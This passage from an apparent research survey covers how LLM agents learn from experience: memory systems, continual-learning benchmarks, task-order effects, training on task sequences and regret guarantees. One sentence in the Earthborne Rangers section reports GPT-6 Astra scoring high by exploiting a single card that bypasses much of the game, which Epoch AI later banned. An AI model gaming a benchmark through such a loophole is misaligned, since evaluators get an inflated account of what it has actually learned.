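Dedicated memory systems did worse overall than keeping the whole conversation, although Mem0 matched it on gain. Keeping the whole conversation is easier in sequences of at most 120 jobs than it would be over years of work.

The leading system's gain came largely from one sequence, furniture sales. The system's totals imply a normalised gain of 71 per cent in that sequence, between 23 and 25 per cent in the database, radio and bug-fixing sequences, 7 per cent in survival and 3 per cent in poker. Without furniture sales, its average gain would be 16 per cent.

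Memory sometimes made agents perform worse. Over 120 hands of poker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (a standard bet) without notes and 115 with its notepad. In the sales sequence, an agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and forecast almost constant sales for five years. A year later, it decided it had underestimated demand and forecast growth of about 16 per cent a year. The true growth rates never changed, so the agent was giving too much weight to its latest result.

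Each figure with memory is an average over five runs, except for Codex, which had only one run in most sequences. Asawa and colleagues ran the version without memory only once per system and sequence, so the confidence intervals don't cover chance variation in that baseline. In poker, four GPT-5.4 systems won 81, 90, 134 and 142 big blinds without memory. Their prompts may have differed, but this spread of 61 big blinds is larger than any of the four changes with memory, which ranged from −38 to 2.

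### Newer models and human players

All these models date from April 2026 or earlier. In late November 2026, the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* still listed the same twelve systems. Its averages differ somewhat from the paper's, and the top system there averages 19.6 per cent reward and 24.1 per cent gain.

Newer models have been tested on Earthborne Rangers, a complex and little-known card game. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that scores stayed flat over as many as 30 playthroughs. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a page that the research group keeps up to date, describes a learning score similar to gain. It subtracts the better of two results without practice from the better of the last two results after eight practice playthroughs. By October 2026, however, practice added five objectives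 out of 21 for Claude Opus 5.5 in one setting, and two or three for other frontier models.

The learning score excludes everything that happens during practice, so it measures the final policy rather than lifetime reward. The agents also play the same game every time, so the score measures learning within one context. An agent can also score high without learning broadly. GPT-6 Astra did far better than earlier models by exploiting one card that lets a player avoid much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had also used the card, and Epoch AI has since banned it.

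ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, counts the actions an agent takes while exploring. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's March 2026 report, *ARC-AGI-3*, the score for a level depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a human who is also new to the game. The ratio of human to agent actions is squared, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent. Human performance is a useful baseline because people start with the same information about the game as the agent and their performance is known to be achievable.

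Frontier models scored under 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. An agent would score 79 per cent if it took about 12.5 per cent more actions than the human on every level. Current models can therefore learn an unfamiliar game almost as efficiently as people, but the test doesn't measure whether they carry knowledge from one job to another over months.

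How fast an agent improves can matter more than how good it eventually becomes. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, followed agents for 12 hours on each of 134 tasks and fitted their average score after t hours with

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β),

where S_max is the eventual score and t_mid the time needed to reach half of it. The model GLM 5.1 has the highest S_max, 0.63, but needs 4.8 hours to get halfway. Claude Opus 4.8 has an S_max of 0.55 and needs 0.8 hours. After 12 hours the fitted curves give 0.38 for GLM 5.1 and 0.51 for Opus 4.8. If the curves continued to hold, GLM 5.1 would overtake Opus 4.8 after about 15 days.

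### The order of the tasks

Ye and colleagues tested two memory methods on three collections of web-browsing tasks, using GPT-5-mini. Agent Workflow Memory stores the steps of successful attempts, and ReasoningBank stores more general lessons from successes and failures. Earlier studies usually ran such agents once, with the tasks in numbered order. Ye and colleagues ran each experiment three times and also shuffled the tasks.

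The memory often made results less predictable, raising the standard deviation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On tasks involving GitLab, a site for software projects, the gap between the best and worst of three runs was 4.4 percentage points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Chance events in early tasks affect what the agent writes down, and those notes then affect later tasks.

The agent without memory completed 54.8 per cent of WebArena's 812 tasks. Adding memory with ReasoningBank raised this by 1.5 points in the original order, a gain too small to distinguish from chance with three runs, but lowered it by 4.5 points, or about 37 tasks, in shuffled orders. The agent with memory benefited from the original order because that order happens to start with easy tasks. Success without memory falls from around 75 per cent at the beginning to below 40 per cent after task 150.

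The agents did worse on shuffled tasks, which are closer to the random draws from D that most of the theory assumes. Their memory caused the negative transfer that Brunskill and Li designed their method to prevent.

Some of the harmful notes concerned the hidden part of the context. The agent could act only through a browser, but the language model that wrote the notes lacked this information and kept recommending programming interfaces. Describing the environment more clearly and giving the note-writing model feedback and scoring criteria recovered 31 per cent of the loss, but the cause of the rest is unknown.

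### Training agents to learn from earlier tasks

Ordinary training rewards a model for solving each task from scratch, so it doesn't reward writing useful notes. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead train a model on sequences of different tasks in one environment. After each task, the model writes a hint that becomes part of its instructions for the next task. The training algorithm credits each attempt with the average reward of that task and all later ones in the sequence. In a sequence of four tasks, the first attempt gets a credit of 0.75 if the model fails that task but learns enough to solve the other three, and 0.25 if it solves only the first. The first attempt's credit is the total reward over the sequence divided by the number of tasks, so maximizing it also maximizes lifetime reward.

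One test environment clearly separates the visible context from the hidden context. The agent has to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. It sees the map, but it isn't told which directions its four moves, named A, B, C and D, will take it. The directions are assigned at random and stay the same within an environment. An agent with holes on three sides has a 75 per cent chance of falling in on its first move, however capable it is.

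| Success of Qwen3-8B | First task | Fourth task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18% | 28% | 10 points |
| After training | 45% | 76% | 31 points |

Training improved performance on the first task by 27 points, none of which came from using earlier hints. Performance on the fourth task improved by 48 points, so roughly 21 of those points came from better use of experience. Agents trained on sequences of four tasks also improved on harder lakes with sequences of eight. In a simulated computer terminal, where the tasks in a sequence had little in common, agents did no better on later tasks than on early ones.

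Chen and colleagues then trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, to discover equations from data, control simple physical systems and find efficient routes across a grid. Before training, this model did worse on later grid tasks than on the first, because its own hints and the partial map confused it. After training, it roughly matched Qwen3.8-Max, a much stronger model, on all three kinds of task.

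LaMer, a method from Jiang and colleagues that gives a small model up to three attempts at each task, also rewards later success. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, its success rate rose from 42.4 per cent on the first attempt to 55.9 per cent within three. The best conventionally trained model rose only from 41.6 to 44.1 per cent, although both methods used the same number of attempts per training update. The conventional model had become good at one way of solving a puzzle and mostly repeated that approach after failing.

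But an agent with a stream of different jobs usually can't retry a failed one, so it loses reward when it explores. The setting in *Connect the Dots* is closer to that situation.

### A regret guarantee for a fixed language model

*CASCADE* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent can have sublinear regret even if its language model never changes. The agent stores each successful job, with its solution, as a case. When a new job arrives, a fixed search program lists similar cases, and a small network that keeps learning picks the one with the highest sum of predicted success and a bonus for uncertainty. The language model then solves the job with that case as an example.

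The regret on each job has two parts:

(best possible solution − best stored case) + (best stored case − chosen case),

where the value of a case is the model's probability of success when it sees that case. Over K jobs, the second part adds up to a regret of order √K. The first adds up to order K^((d−1)/d), where d > 1 is roughly the number of independent ways in which requests vary. With d = 10, halving the average loss from missing cases takes 1,024 times as many jobs. Modi and colleagues' method for smoothly varying contexts has the same problem with many measurements.

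The guarantee for the first part assumes that similar requests have similar solutions, that similar requests recur often enough, and that the model always has some chance of success. The first assumption fails when a database changes so that the same question needs a different query. The third can fail with weak models, for example when every method failed at recommending medication with the smallest model tested. The loss from missing cases can disappear only if the model also succeeds reliably once it sees a good enough example.

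In the experiments, the success rate counts every job, including the early ones, so it is close to lifetime reward. On questions about hospital records, the agent succeeded in 20.8 per cent of jobs without memory, 44.0 per cent when it reused similar cases, and 55.8 per cent when it also learned which cases to choose. Reusing similar cases accounted for about two thirds of the improvement.

The proof treats each job as one round of a contextual bandit, which suits a medical diagnosis. In a simulated household, where a job can take 30 steps, the bandit learns only to choose which earlier attempt to show the model. The guarantee doesn't cover which drawer the agent opens next, how opening it affects later steps, or how one job affects later ones. If the agent fixes one bug in a way that makes the next harder to fix, the bandit still records a success.

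Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, keep track of effects within a job. Their memory records each state and action together with the discounted reward that followed. When the agent reaches a similar state, it estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better that action did than the average, and adjusts the model's probabilities by exponential weights, as OPO-CMDP does:

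π′(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) × exp(β × advantage(s, a)).

On WebArena's shopping tasks, the agent succeeded in 41.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 24.1 per cent without learning and 30.8 per cent for the best other method that left the model unchanged. But it tried each task five times in a row, so some of the improvement came from repeating the same task. Li and colleagues prove that the estimated advantages converge to the true ones, but they do not prove how quickly, so their theorems do not bound regret.
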